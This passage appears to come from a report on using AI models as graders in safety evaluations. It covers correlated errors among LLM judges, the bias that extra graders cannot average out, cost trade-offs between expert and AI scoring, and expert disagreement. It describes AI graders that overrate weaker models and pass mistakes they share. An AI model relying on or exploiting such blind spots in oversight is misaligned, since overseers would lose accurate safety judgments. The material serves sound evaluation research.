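Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a set of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Because models share errors, a model used as a grader will tend to pass answers that contain mistakes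 it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models weaker than itself.

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 items from each of three language-reasoning datasets, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. On one dataset, all nine models were wrong about 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model on that dataset, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on the other two.

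Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better, on both general and safety-related material. The table gives the number of independent graders that would carry as much information, by the formula from the grant panels:

| Study | Graders | Material | Worth in independent graders |
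|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from seven developers | language reasoning | 2.2–2.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | language reasoning | 2.0–2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five small open models | general responses | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | general responses | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | the same three | safety comparisons | 1.4 |

People's errors were correlated too, but less so. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8.

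On the general material, the three leading models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On the safety comparisons, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote among them was right 68% of the time, about the same as the 69% for five much smaller models. With 300 comparisons, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

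Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels, since a wrong label makes every correct grader look wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for their ten small graders and found little change in the correlation. They note that systematically biased labels could still distort it.

Choosing graders that make different errors helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced up to two members of each, usually with weaker models whose errors were less similar. This raised a measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points.

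### Why more AI graders don't remove a shared bias

A grader's error on an answer has three parts: a bias that all the graders share on every answer, such as a tendency to pass anything that begins with a refusal; an error that they share on that particular answer; and the grader's own error. Adding graders averages out only their individual errors, while adding answers also averages out the errors they share on particular answers. Neither reduces the bias shared on every answer, and the correlations above don't include it because a constant error has no variance. As with the grant panels, graders can agree and still share such a bias, but comparing their scores with a random sample of trusted scores can reveal it.

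In the worked example, suppose the team uses the average of three AI graders instead of one, which triples the cost of AI grading to 0.03. If the graders' errors were unrelated and averaged zero, *M* would fall from 0.05 to 0.017, and the best mix would have 18% of the variance of human grading alone instead of 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, *M* falls only to 0.037, and the variance is slightly higher than with one grader, so the two extra graders aren't worth their cost.

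### How well AI graders do on safety questions

Some validation studies are more encouraging than Hossain and colleagues' result. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five models from five developers matched that of three trained people on 92.2% of 500 responses. The researchers attributed 61.5% of the 39 disagreements about harmfulness to borderline severity, 25.6% to cultural context, and 12.8% to clear errors by the models. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI graders' severity scores for final responses correlated at 0.82 with people's scores, compared with 0.78 between people, though on only 80 examples.

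AI graders that agree closely with human graders on a typical sample may not do so on other material. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit against 6,642 human-verified labels in which AI safety graders were much less accurate on ambiguous material and on material unlike what they had seen before. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to find new behaviour, so a team should expect some loss of accuracy and check the graders on answers from the model it is testing.

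### Choosing the test and its grading together

The formula for the best share assumes that answers are free to produce, which is reasonable for a question set but wrong for agent tasks. If producing an answer costs *t*, every answer costs at least *t* + *c*, so *t* + *c* replaces *c* in the formula.

Suppose an expert score costs $25, an AI score costs 25 cents, and a team wants a standard error of 5 percentage points, with *V* and *M* as before. One test is a question set with nearly free answers, and the other is a set of agent tasks at $10 per trial, about what AISI paid on average for its long hacking trials. The total costs are:

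| Share of answers that experts score | Question set | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| all | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| 32% | $1,180 | $2,600 |
| 5% | $720 | $5,520 |

The best share for experts to score is 5% for the question set and 32% for the agent tasks. If experts scored only 5% of the agent trials, the team would have to pay for 480 trials instead of 100, which would cost more than having experts score everything.

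With $3,400, a team whose experts score everything can afford only the question set. If the experts score only the best share for each test, the team can afford both tests for $3,320. The experts' work for the two tests also falls from about 33 hours to 12, which matters if staff time is the tighter limit.

A team that picks its tests at the full grading price before looking for savings would miss this option. It should list each test as several knapsack items, one for each grading plan, and buy at most one of them, as with the different test sizes in the AISI case. The list can include a version that uses only AI graders, but that version's worth should reflect its unchecked bias. For pass-or-fail scores, the bias can't exceed *M*, so a team with recent evidence that *M* is small may accept it for a rough screen.

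### When the experts disagree

The method treats the expensive score as the truth, but experts may disagree on hard safety questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the criterion. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses concerning ADHD.

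Much of the disagreement was systematic, so adding more psychiatrists would not have solved the problem. One criterion was whether the response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5 on this criterion, and another gave 163 of those a 2. The stricter one wanted the response to say explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a standard that no expert holds. The developers interviewed in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) were divided over whether such disagreement is an obstacle to overcome or a natural result of people's different views of safety.

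The objection is much weaker for tests with a clear criterion. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), two experts scored 400 responses about physical risks using reference answers and fixed criteria, and their agreement was between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. For many hacking tasks, a program can check whether the attack worked. An organisation can also settle some disputes with a written rule, such as one on whether a response must say that it comes from an AI. This makes the scores consistent, but the organisation is then responsible for the choice.

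If experts make random errors that average zero, the corrected estimate is still right on average, but reaching the same precision costs more. Suppose these errors add 0.05 to both *V* and *M* in the worked example. The best mix still has only 43% of the variance of expert grading alone, but its variance is 81% higher than it would be with error-free experts.

Switching to AI graders doesn't avoid systematic disagreement, because their scores also follow some standard, even if nobody chose it. A better approach is to estimate the result separately under each expert's standard. The team can reuse the same answers and AI scores, so it only has to buy more expert scores. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes statistical models that estimate graders' individual tendencies alongside the test result.

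If a model must give acceptable responses at least 90% of the time and the estimates under three standards are 93%, 95% and 97%, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision, provided the estimates are precise enough. If the estimates are 80%, 91% and 96%, the organisation has to decide which standard to apply, and buying more scores won't settle that question.
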